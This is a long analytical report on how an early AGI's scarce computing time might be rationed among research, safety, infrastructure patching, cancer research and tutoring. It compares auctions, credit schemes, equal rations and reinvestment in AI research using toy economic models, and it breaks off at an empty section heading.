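# Rationing an early AGI: who should get its scarce computing time, and for what

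## What an early AGI's time is and why it has to be rationed

In September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a post called *Abundant Intelligence* in favour of building far more data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or it might give every student on earth a tutor. (The industry measures its largest data centres by the electrical power they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) If capacity ran short, someone would have to choose which of the two to put first. Altman thought nobody wanted to make that choice, and concluded that more capacity should be built.

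The example is loose as a forecast. The Independent objected, in *ChatGPT boss predicts when AI could cure cancer*, that cancer is hundreds of diseases, and that an AI very good at finding correlations might still not grasp the mechanism behind even one of them. The example works better as a description of a choice, because capacity takes time to add. Altman wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new infrastructure every week, and he expected it to take years to reach that pace. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A developer that runs short can rent a little more at a higher price, but its stock of chips is close to fixed in any given week, so an hour given to one user is unavailable to others. Cheaper AI may not end the shortage either,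 since lower prices lead to much more use, according to Altman. Anthropic already reports more demand than it can serve.

Rationing here means any way of determining who gets the hours, including price. A company that declines to choose between cancer research and tutoring will still have a price list, a queue or a usage cap, and these determine how much time each gets, whether or not anyone thought about cancer research when setting them.

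### The terms

People use the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely. Altman calls it weakly defined and uses it to mean, roughly, a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. The economist Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computers. In this report, "early AGI" has a more modest meaning: the first AI systems that can do most expert intellectual work, at a time when running them is still expensive. Their time has to be rationed because many people would want to use systems this capable, and the expense of running them limits how much work they can do.

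Compute is the computing capacity (chips, power and time) used to train and run AI models. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large body of data. Inference is running the finished model to get work from it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats compute as the key input to both, so the two compete for it.

A copy is one running instance of the model, and many copies can run at once on separate chips. A copy-hour is one copy working for one hour. It is the unit of AGI time that people will have to share out.

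The opportunity cost of a copy-hour is the value of the best other use it could have had. If a developer offers free tutoring with a copy that would otherwise have screened drug candidates, the opportunity cost of the lesson is the value of the lost screening. In Restrepo's model, even human wages converge in the long run to the opportunity cost of the compute that could do the same work.

### How a copy-hour differs from an expert's hour

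A hospital with one outstanding oncologist cannot make a second one by Thursday. A developer with one outstanding model can, by loading it onto another set of chips, and the new copy arrives fully trained. So talent stops being the scarce thing and hardware takes its place. (The copies also share the same blind spots, and a hundred of them will probably disagree with each other less usefully than a hundred people would.)

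Copies of a general model can also switch from oncology to patching a power company's software with a new set of instructions, which a human oncologist cannot do. Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use, as quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company needed years of heavy investment to build software that assigns work to four families of chips across several cloud providers. Compute is therefore harder to move between uses than the word "fungible" suggests. Anthropic warns investors that it could end up holding leased infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, and Gan gives the example of compute built for training once training has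 ended. Even so, human experts cannot be reassigned nearly as easily. Because the compute is so flexible, every use competes with every other, and the developer cannot excuse neglecting one by saying that its staff have the wrong training.

A copy-hour cannot be saved for later. If chips sit idle, those hours are lost, and the developer has usually paid for them anyway. Anthropic, for example, told investors that its compute base did not fluctuate with demand in the period. A provider also has to keep spare capacity for busy moments. For this reason, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a rough estimate of the world's AI workforce, assumes that commercial services use only half their capacity. Using a night-time hour in such a service displaces little other work. Work that can wait, such as a long batch of simulations, can use that hour without harming anyone,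 while a student stuck on homework due tomorrow needs help sooner.

The results of the work, however, can be saved. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) points out that knowledge produced by AI does not wear out with use, although producing it takes scarce computing and energy. Producing a proof, repairing a piece of software or finding a drug target takes copy-hours only once, and then any number of people can benefit, whereas a tutoring session mostly benefits one student. This difference between Altman's two uses favours research only if the research succeeds, and a lesson is much more likely to succeed.

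### Four choices that are easy to run together

"Who should get the AGI?" hides at least four decisions, and an argument that settles one of them often leaves the others open.

Training new models competes with running existing ones for the same chips. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) describes training a frontier model as a burst that uses tens of gigawatt-hours over weeks or months, and inference as a continuous flow of small requests. Chips that are training the next model do no work for users in the meantime, but the result is a better or cheaper model later. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that about 44 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to running models and the rest to training and experiments.

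The developer also uses its own model. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27 per cent of it served paying customers and at least 66 per cent went to training, research and internal use, with free access making up the small remainder. A year earlier, the paying customers' share was as high as 44 per cent. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. The figures combine training with Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff, so we cannot tell from them how many copy-hours the company keeps for itself. On these figures, though, a rule that governed only sales to customers would not cover most of the compute.

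OpenAI has had the same trouble. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the most intense conversations inside the company are about which team gets compute. Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* that Brockman complained on another occasion that public demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch new features and invest in research.

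The time must also be divided among outsiders, including firms, governments, scientists and the public. OpenAI's stated aim, in *Built for broad benefit*, is a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. Brockman was more sober when he spoke to Kim. He thought one dedicated AI chip per person was a good baseline, but said the industry is on course for tens of millions of chips, perhaps somewhat more, and nowhere near billions. Some people will therefore have to wait or go without, and there is no settled principle for choosing them. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) found no agreed definition of "fair" even among people who allocate research computers for a living. Some invoke scientific merit and some national priorities, while others want equal access, or shares in proportion to what each party paid in.

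The last choice, and the least discussed, is whether a developer should use its copy-hours on many short answers or a few long efforts. Altman has suggested that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If that is right, spending ten times the hours on a single problem raises the quality of the answer by one fixed step, when the same hours could have handled ten problems at the old quality. For homework questions, it is clearly better to spread the hours. For a stubborn problem in cell biology, spreading them may be useless, since a hundred shallow attempts can all fail. The two kinds of work also interfere with each other, even when there seem to be enough hours in total. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) raises the possibility that long-running AI agents will take up so much of the fast memory in which a model keeps track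 of its task that short requests won't get enough.

### A running example

The numbers that follow give the discussion a shared example. They are all assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic, and no developer has announced such a system.

If a developer has 800,000 chips free to run its early AGI and each copy needs 8, it can run 100,000 copies at once. Each copy works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person who works 40. If the copies think and write at human speed, they equal about 420,000 full-time workers. Together they supply 16.8 million copy-hours a week.

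Five uses compete for those hours.

1. Next-model research, in which copies design and analyse the experiments that lead to a more capable successor.
2. Safety research, which looks for ways to make such models do what people intend, and to notice when they do not.
3. Infrastructure patching, the work of finding and repairing software flaws in power grids, hospitals and banks before an attacker uses them.
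4. Cancer research.
5. Tutoring.

An even split would give each use 20,000 copies, the equivalent of 84,000 full-time workers, but each use could absorb far more. Tutoring 16.8 million students, a small fraction of the world's schoolchildren, for one hour a week would take the AGI's entire capacity. A week of that capacity could instead go to 420 research projects that each take 40,000 hours, about twenty years of one person's work.

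Even a small share of the AGI's time would be large compared with the existing AI research workforce. Epoch AI guesses that the leading AI companies together employ about 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. A tenth of the example's capacity would give next-model research the equivalent of 42,000 full-time people. That research would also use chips beyond those counted in its copy-hours, because it needs them for experiments as well as for running the copies. If the developer took half the chips for a thirteen-week training run, it would give up 109 million copy-hours, or the work of 210,000 full-time people for a quarter of a year.

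Estimates like the figure of 420,000 vary enormously. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks its 2025 models could already do, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It divided roughly 19 trillion tokens a day (the word fragments that a language model reads or writes) by the number of tokens in a human working day, which it estimated in two ways. Human thinking speed gives about 240,000 tokens a day, which implies some 80 million workers. The tokens that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed for software tasks of known length give 800,000 to 8 million, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. The 7 million figure combines the two results. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000 workers.

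The running example is deliberately near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI assumed the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, for running models. That gives about 15 workers per chip, compared with one worker for every two chips in the example. If the chips are comparable, the early AGI in the example needs nearly thirty times as many chips per worker as GPT-5 did. That may be too pessimistic, in which case there would be less need to ration. Other assumptions are optimistic. One is that every copy is busy around the clock. At the 50 per cent utilisation common in commercial services, the 420,000 workers would shrink to 210,000.

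### Six answers, and a thin literature

Very little has been written on how to divide capacity like this among uses and users. Gan's paper comes closest. It divides one laboratory's compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, and asks which of the other two should get less when safety needs more. But it treats customers as a single block, so it doesn't compare uses such as cancer research and tutoring. *Computable Fairness* (2026) addresses who should get scarce AI compute and on what principle, largely as a matter of keeping a shared system stable and free of monopoly. Litowitz and colleagues work out how many questions the world can put to AI, then argue that deciding which ones are worth asking is the harder problem. A forum post titled *AGI compute allocation* briefly raises the question of how an AGI would divide finite compute among its own sub-agents and which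 tasks it would take first.

In *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), the research group Forethought noted a related gap: people have given much less explicit attention to which of AI's big effects will come first than to how soon AGI will arrive. Forethought also thinks it may be possible to influence the order, and a rule for sharing out copy-hours is one obvious way to do so. Most of the arguments about how to ration an AGI's time, though, have to come from people who were writing about something else, such as auctions, telescope time or scarce medicine.

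Six answers are worth considering. Two give priority to a particular use, while the other four are about who should decide, or by what right, and the uses depend on that.

- Sell each copy-hour to whoever will pay most for it, because a price draws out what the hour is worth to people and the revenue pays for more chips.
- Spend the hours on building better AI, because a cheaper and more capable model would leave more for every other use later.
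- Spend them on safety and defence, because mistakes with such a system may be impossible to undo and attackers will soon have something similar.
- Let the government set the order, because a private company has no mandate to rank a country's needs.
- Have expert committees judge applications, as they do for telescopes and supercomputers, because neither wealth nor office is a good guide to which project deserves the time.
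- Give every person a share as of right, because nobody has a better claim than anyone else to a technology this consequential.

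## Selling it to the highest bidder

A developer with 16.8 million copy-hours to hand out each week cannot know what they are worth to everyone who wants them. A port operator, for example, may have a scheduling problem that a few hundred copy-hours would solve but that nobody outside the port knows about. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that most of the knowledge an economy relies on is scattered among individuals, and that prices let them act on it without first explaining it to a planner. The port operator can buy the copy-hours if a better schedule would save more than they cost. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed running computer systems on the same principle.

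A price also discourages users from exaggerating how urgent their work is. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* points out that users who can choose their own priority have a strong incentive always to ask for the highest, and that an administrator who sets priorities for them will spend a lot of time on it and make errors. When faster service costs more, someone whose simulations can wait will run them at night, when computing time is cheaper.

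Buyers may also change what they ask for in response to prices. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025) describes an auction in which teams inside one organisation bid for computing quotas. The operator sets a starting price for each resource according to how busy it is, then runs a clock auction, raising prices until demand no longer exceeds supply. If one resource is much cheaper than another, a team can redesign its job to use more of the cheaper one, whereas a planner would have to know which jobs could be redesigned this way.

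An internal market like this matters because, judging by Anthropic's figures, a developer may use most of its compute itself. If it followed the economists' argument, its own research teams would have to outbid customers for that compute.

High prices should also increase supply eventually. According to *Incentive Engineering*, owners add processors when the price of processor time exceeds the cost of adding them, and investors already get that signal from chip rental prices. But new capacity takes time to build, so in the short run the price only affects who gets the existing processor time.

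### Restrepo's economy of scarce compute

Restrepo works out what a competitive market would do with compute once AI can perform all economically valuable work. The central problem in his model is how to allocate finite compute and human skill among the kinds of work that produce output. For each kind of work,

work done = human hours + compute used ÷ α,

where α is the compute needed to replace one human hour. Total compute across all kinds of work cannot exceed the available stock.

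Some of this work is a bottleneck, meaning that output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of the work, or the value of a little more of it, also does. Restrepo's likely examples include energy, logistics, science and national security. He calls the rest supplementary work, or accessory work in his July 2025 draft. The economy can keep growing while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed and its price stays modest. Hospitality and crafts may belong in this group, and Restrepo thinks academic economics might too. In the long run the market automates every bottleneck, since a fixed human workforce in any one of them would limit the growth of everything else, but it may leave some supplementary work to people.

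Compute then sets the value of human work. If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s)).

Here Q is the stock of compute, and A is the output from one more unit of it. H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and CEU(s) is the compute needed to replace one of them in the most compute-intensive work they can do. Each earns a wage of A × CEU(s). Suppose a copy-hour sells for $50. A person whose hour of work would take three copy-hours to replace earns $150 an hour. An employer will not pay more, because copies would do the same work for $150. Competition keeps the wage from falling below $150, because each hour the person works frees three copy-hours that somebody else would buy. People doing supplementary work that the market has not automated earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, because if they earned more, automating their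 work would be profitable.

An early AGI arrives during the transition, when compute is still the constraint. In Restrepo's model, the market first automates the tasks within each skill that need the least compute, and the value of compute starts high and falls as the stock grows. So if a copy-hour costs $200 and a good human tutor charges $40 an hour, then even without a rule about tutoring, most families will keep the tutor, and the copy will go where it replaces something more expensive.

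Restrepo also asks how much compute science should get. If g is the growth rate of compute, the best long-run share is

g ÷ (βρ + (1 + β)γg).

β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and γ is its dislike of uneven consumption over time. With compute growing 20 per cent a year, a discount rate of 2 per cent, and β and γ both equal to 1, science should get 48 per cent. Raising γ to 2 cuts that to 24 per cent. Science should get more than its long-run share at first if the economy has scientific catching up to do. These are the shares that a planner would choose to maximise welfare. Private buyers would choose them only if they captured the full value of their discoveries, which they rarely do.

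The model supports selling as a way to get the most output from limited compute. But it measures output at market value, regardless of who receives it, and Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of compute.

### Harvard's market in computer time

In 1968 Ivan Sutherland, a pioneer of computer graphics, described a futures market for time on Harvard's PDP-1, an early minicomputer. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues call it the earliest computing market they know of in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (2008). Users bid for future sessions in a currency called yen, which could buy only machine time. A higher bid displaced a lower one and freed the loser's yen for another slot, so popular hours cost more than unpopular ones. Users got their yen back after each session, which avoided the rush to spend leftover funds that comes with monthly budgets.

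More important projects got larger budgets of yen. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011) relays Sutherland's report that users learned to bid properly over time.

The scheme shows that people can ration a scarce machine among themselves by price. But somebody at Harvard had already decided whose projects mattered more, and the market only determined when each project ran, so the scheme does not show that cash would rank their work correctly.

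Shneidman, Ng and colleagues write in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that research on pricing computer time soon faded because the schemes were complicated for what they achieved and most users of a shared machine cooperated anyway. Firms competing for an early AGI would have less reason to cooperate, so a market might be worth the complexity.

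### When the richest bidder has the smallest need

Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need. Suppose three bidders want the same block of 1,000 copy-hours. A public hospital would patch the software that runs its wards, a cancer laboratory would test a new idea, and a tutoring firm would serve wealthy families. Suppose also that we could measure the good each would do in a common unit, which in reality we can't.

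| Bidder | Good done by the 1,000 copy-hours | Good done by $1,000 in the bidder's hands | Highest cash bid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital | 90 | 3 | $30,000 |
| Cancer laboratory | 60 | 1 | $60,000 |
| Tutoring firm | 30 | 0.25 | $120,000 |

Each bidder will pay up to the amount that would do as much good if spent elsewhere. The ranking by bids is therefore the exact reverse of the ranking by need, even though everyone bids honestly. In an auction with rising bids, the tutoring firm wins at just over $60,000, when the laboratory drops out.

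An economist can reply that the money hasn't disappeared. How much good the sale does depends heavily on who receives it. If the hospital received the $60,000, and each $1,000 did as much good as the first, the hospital would gain 180 units, twice what the copy-hours would have given it. The tutoring firm would still gain 15 units after paying, so selling the hours and giving the hospital the money would be much better than giving it the hours. If the $60,000 went instead to shareholders as rich as the tutoring firm's clients, the total gain would be only 30 units.

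Martin Weitzman compared selling a scarce good with handing out equal rations in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity to Those Who Need It Most?* (1977). He had in mind goods that society wants to reach the people with the greatest need. A simple version of his model gives person i the demand

a + eᵢ − b × mᵢ × p,

where eᵢ is how far the person's need exceeds the average and p is the price. The value of an extra dollar to that person is mᵢ, which is high for the poor and averages 1, and b measures how strongly demand responds to price. The ideal allocation would follow eᵢ and ignore differences in mᵢ. An equal ration misses the ideal by eᵢ, because it ignores need. A sale misses it by b × p × (mᵢ − 1), because it lets wealth in. Averaging the squares of these errors, selling does better when

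variance of e > b² × p² × variance of m.

Prices therefore do better than rations when wants vary a lot and incomes are similar, and worse when the reverse is true. The condition includes the square of the price, p, so extreme scarcity, which raises p, makes wealth matter more.

People's need for copy-hours and their ability to pay both vary widely, so comparing the two gives no single answer for all users. Established companies have enormously different needs and can often borrow to pay for a profitable project, so a sale should do fairly well at getting hours to the companies that need them most. Schoolchildren who want a weekly lesson have much more similar needs, but their parents' means are very unequal, so rations look better for them. It would make sense to sell hours to companies and ration them among schoolchildren.

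Mohammad Akbarpour, Piotr Dworczak and Scott Duke Kominers took up the problem again in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (2024). They let the designer combine prices with rationing and vary the quality of what people receive. The designer cannot see directly whom society most wants to help, but can observe what people will pay and perhaps a label such as where they live. The best design depends mainly on how well those observations predict who deserves the help. If low bidders are mostly poor, it may be worth charging less than the market price and rationing access, even though some hours will go to people who value them less. If bids are a poor guide to poverty, it is usually better to charge the market price and spend the revenue well. Applied to an early AGI, this favours cheap, rationed access where a low bid usually means the bidder has little money, as it may with tutoring. A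 low bid from a software company is weaker evidence of need, since its project may simply be weak.

### The same auction with equal credits

A developer could keep the auction but replace cash with credits. Suppose the three bidders each receive 20 credits a week, which they can save but can spend only on copy-hours. Each bids 20 credits for a block in an ordinary week, and proportionally more when the block would do more good. The hospital has just discovered a dangerous flaw, so a block would do 90 units of good there instead of the usual 30, and the hospital bids 60 credits. The laboratory and the tutoring firm are having an ordinary week and bid 20 each, so the hospital wins, as it should.

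The next week the hospital's need is back to 30. Exams are approaching, so the tutoring firm's need rises from 30 to 45, and it bids 30 credits. The laboratory could still do 60 units of good, but it could do that every week, so it bids 20 and loses. Equal credits have removed the effect of wealth, but a credit bid mainly shows how a bidder's need this week compares with its own need in other weeks, not whose work is more valuable overall.

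Splitting the hours makes such mistakes smaller. In *Tycoon*, a market for computing resources, users bid from limited credit budgets and receive shares in proportion to their bids. Under that rule, the hospital would get 600 of the 1,000 copy-hours in the first week, and the laboratory would still get about 286 in the second. Proportional sharing suits work that divides easily, but a research project that needs all 1,000 hours at once would go unfinished.

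The best evidence for credit auctions comes from food banks. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 food banks in the United States, used to offer them loads in queue order. In 2005 it gave them a currency called shares, which they can spend only on food, and let them bid for loads. Food banks serving more poor people receive more shares, and Feeding America redistributes spent shares among all the food banks. Canice Prendergast, an economist who helped design the system, studied the change in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022). Food banks chose very different food from what the queue had sent them, and got it from much closer by. Small food banks obtained 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss in nutritional quality. He estimated that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or about $115 million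 a year.

That is a large gain from moving the same kind of goods around, and the richest food banks still couldn't buy everything. But the setting was favourable, because food banks share a purpose, bid repeatedly, and serve areas where the number of poor people is a reasonable guide to how many shares each food bank should have. We have no similar number for deciding how many shares a cancer laboratory should have compared with a power company.

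Credit markets for computing have had a more mixed record. AuYoung and colleagues ran one, Bellagio, for six months on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers, and another, Mirage, on a shared set of sensors. A central bank gave each user a starting balance and a number of shares. The bank divided winners' payments among all accounts in proportion to their shares, so users who stayed away at busy times built up credits for later. A tax on balances above the starting level discouraged hoarding. AuYoung and colleagues considered the two systems mostly successful, but selling machine hours in a sliding window of time made the system unusable for some people and let others manipulate it. Shneidman and colleagues list further problems with invented currencies: heavy users run out, people who leave or hoard take credits out of circulation, and newcomers' starting balances cause inflation.

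These can probably be managed with careful rules, but setting the budgets is harder. If a committee must first decide that the hospital deserves three times as many credits as the tutoring firm, it could just serve the hospital first. Levinthal proposed something like this to his Stanford colleagues in *Allocation of SUMEX Computer Resources* (1974). Instead of a currency, he wanted a few classes of users with different priorities, and a top class small enough to keep the load acceptable. Credits, however, let the hospital choose which of its own jobs are urgent and save up for an emergency. That advantage grows with the number of jobs and how much their urgency varies.

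A developer would also have to decide whether bidders can sell their credits for cash. If they can, wealth again determines who gets the hours, but a hospital that sells its credits at least receives the money.

### Questions whose value nobody knows yet

Credits do not help a bidder who does not know what an answer will be worth. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 that buyers cannot judge the value of information until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Litowitz and colleagues apply this to AI. An insurer that wants 10,000 routine letters processed knows what the work is worth, while a biologist with a hunch about an unknown mechanism does not. They conclude that a market will favour routine commercial work over exploratory research, and that efficient pricing of AI queries is impossible in principle.

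This goes too far, because buyers can base their bids on expected value. Suppose a research project needs 40,000 copy-hours and has a one-in-twenty chance of producing something worth $100 million. Its expected value is $5 million, or $125 per copy-hour. If the insurer will pay $100 per copy-hour for its letters, a drug company running a hundred such projects can outbid it, since a few successes will pay for the failures.

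A small laboratory that can afford only one project is in a worse position, because it will probably lose everything. It could look for an investor, but the investor will want to hear the idea before paying, and may then no longer need the laboratory. Arrow's problem applies here, and it favours large organisations at least as much as it favours routine questions. The problem is weaker when someone buys the copy-hour itself, because the buyer knows it is getting an hour of work and has to pay whether or not the answer is useful.

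### Benefits to people who did not bid

The drug company's figure of $125 is also correct only if the company keeps the whole benefit. If it can capture only a fifth, because competitors learn from the discovery and patients gain more than they pay, the project is worth $25 per copy-hour to the company. The insurer would then easily outbid it, although the drug research is worth more to society than the insurer's letters. Litowitz and colleagues make a similar comparison between a question about how antibiotic resistance works and one about getting more clicks on advertisements. The advertiser may even bid more than the answer is worth to society, since some of those clicks would otherwise have gone to a rival.

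Patching has the same problem. A power company will pay for the losses it expects to avoid, but its bid leaves out much of the harm a blackout would do to hospitals and shops. Better security is partly a public good, meaning people benefit whether or not they paid. Future people cannot bid at all. Litowitz and colleagues calculate that at a 5 per cent discount rate, a benefit fifty years away counts for less than a tenth of the same benefit today. A buyer who discounts at that rate will put little money into a cure that arrives in 2075.

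Economists' standard reply is to keep the auction and correct the bids. A government could pay the drug company the missing $100 per copy-hour as a subsidy. The company could then bid the full $125 for its research, and the auction would still decide which hours it got. But the government has to estimate how much of the benefit goes to outsiders, and the company will want a high estimate. A prize avoids some of this by paying only for a result, such as a working antibiotic, without choosing the winner in advance. It helps less when nobody can describe the result beforehand, and the small laboratory still needs money for copy-hours while it works.

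For inequality, the equivalent reply is to redistribute money and leave AGI time to the market. People could then buy copy-hours if they wanted them, or medicine and food if those mattered more. The hospital's 180 units show how powerful this can be. Restrepo suggests two ways to do it, a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, whose returns everyone receives. (A claim to equal shares of the AGI's time itself needs a further argument.)

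I doubt that this reply is enough for an early AGI, even if it is right in principle.

Without a transfer, the hospital gets neither the copy-hours nor the $60,000. Funding a transfer by taxing the owners of compute takes legislation, and the scarcity may ease before any money is paid out. Many of the people who need help also live in countries that cannot tax those owners. A developer could act sooner by giving away part of its auction revenue, but choosing who receives the money is not much easier than choosing who receives the copy-hours.

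## Using it first to build better AI

A developer can also keep its copy-hours and use them to work on the next model. If 100,000 copies spend a few months finding a way to halve the chips each copy needs, the same hardware will run 200,000. Tutoring and cancer research can then have twice as much time as before. By this reasoning, an hour of tutoring early on uses up much more than an hour, because the copy could have spent that time helping to create more hours later.

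How much this matters depends on how fast the AGI can multiply its own capacity and how long everyone else can wait.

### A toy model of reinvestment

In this toy model, K is the developer's capacity, and K = 1 at the start. In the running example that is 100,000 copies, or about 73 million copy-hours a month. The developer reinvests a share s of its capacity in building better AI, and the rest does useful work for other people. Capacity grows at the rate

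dK/dt = g × s × K,

and useful work builds up at the rate (1 − s) × K until a date T, after which nothing counts. T could be the date when chips become plentiful. A unit of useful work is what the starting capacity does in a month, and every unit counts the same whenever it comes.

Suppose T − t months remain. Over the next month, a unit of capacity can either do one unit of useful work or be reinvested. Reinvesting it adds about g units of capacity, which can do g × (T − t) units of useful work before T. Reinvestment is better as long as g × (T − t) is greater than 1, which holds until 1/g months before T. The same comparison applies to every unit of capacity, so the best plan is to reinvest everything until then and nothing afterwards.

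If full reinvestment doubles capacity every four months, g is about 0.173 a month and 1/g is about 5.8 months. With a horizon of 24 months, the developer reinvests for about 18.2 months, and its capacity grows to 23.5 times its starting level. In the remaining time it does about 136 units of useful work, compared with 24 if it had never reinvested.

The model also implies a threshold for exceptions. Each copy-hour of useful work at the start means about 23.5 fewer copy-hours of useful work at the end. This ratio halves every four months and reaches one at the switch. Patching a hospital's software in the first week is therefore worthwhile if an hour of it does more than 23.5 times as much good as an hour of ordinary work two years later. Some patches would easily meet that threshold, but most help with homework would not.

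These results depend heavily on the speed of doubling.

| Time for capacity to double | Months of full reinvestment | Useful work by month 24 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 months | 18.2 | 136 |
| 8 months | 12.5 | 34 |
| 12 months | 6.7 | 25.5 |
| 17 months or more | 0 | 24 |

At a twelve-month doubling, everyone waits more than half a year for a gain of 6 per cent, which is hardly worth the trouble.

### If the later benefits may never come

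The developer might lose everything it was saving up for. Thieves could steal the model, a rival could make it worthless, or a government could shut it down after an accident. Let h be the monthly rate at which such a loss happens, so that useful work in month t counts only with the probability that no loss has come before it. The developer should then stop reinvesting when the time left is

−ln(1 − h/g) ÷ h.

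At h = 0.1, roughly a one-in-ten chance each month, the switch comes about 8.6 months before the end instead of 5.8. Expected useful work is about 18 units, compared with 9 without reinvestment, and the opening price of a copy-hour is about 3 instead of 23.5. If h is at least as large as g, reinvestment never increases expected useful work, because the developer can expect to lose capacity at least as fast as it builds it.

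At h = 0.1 the best plan yields 18 units on average, but it delivers no useful work for more than 15 months, and the chance of a loss before then is nearly four in five. Anyone who wants to be fairly sure of getting something from the AGI should start the useful work earlier.

### Do the returns stay constant?

The toy model assumes that each doubling takes four months, however many have already happened. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show how special that assumption is in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and ask how much a 1 per cent rise in it speeds up the search for further improvements if the developer gets no extra chips or staff. If the search speeds up by exactly 1 per cent, growth is steady and exponential, as in the toy model. If it speeds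 up by more than that, progress accelerates, and if by less, progress gradually fizzles out.

Their rough test multiplies three quantities.

- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- The response of capabilities to efficiency is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for comparing AI models.
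- The response of research effort to capabilities is the extra research effort that comes from one more point on that index. Almost nobody has measured it.

The product exceeds 1 if each extra point adds at least 15 per cent to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point recently added about 9 per cent. They took the fourfold gain from using Claude that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey, and spread it over the 16 points Claude's score rose between early 2025 and mid-2026. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the return per point is rising.

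Reinvestment can still be worthwhile when the response is below the threshold. A gain of 9 per cent per point makes the product about 0.6. As a rough illustration, suppose capacity grows at g × s × K^0.6, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The best plan is then to reinvest for about 13 months, and it yields about 55 units of useful work. That is much less than 136, but more than twice what the developer would get by never reinvesting.

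More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which published an R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. The index rates research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. No measured work reached AL5. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate them, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 explained in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Even if Claude judges its own contribution fairly, the index measures who does the work and provides little evidence of how much faster the work goes.

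METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Six weeks earlier, he adds, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at no less than 1.5 times. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought AI was responsible for most of the change. It also warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

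METR saw no clear sign of diminishing returns, but employees report much larger gains than the company achieves. Employees with the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*, yet the models improved only twice as fast. Some of the difference is surely optimism, and some probably arises because AI has not sped up every step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described one such step, the human review of code, as the new constraint. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merged each day that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree.

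None of this measures g, because g is a return per copy-hour and nobody outside the companies knows how many copy-hours the speed-up took. It may have taken a great many. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If a developer doubles its pace by using 100 times as much AI labour, the next doubling could require a very large amount of additional labour. The evidence is good enough to conclude that AI adds something to AI research, but a four-month doubling from copy-hours alone is still a guess.

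### How laboratories divide their compute

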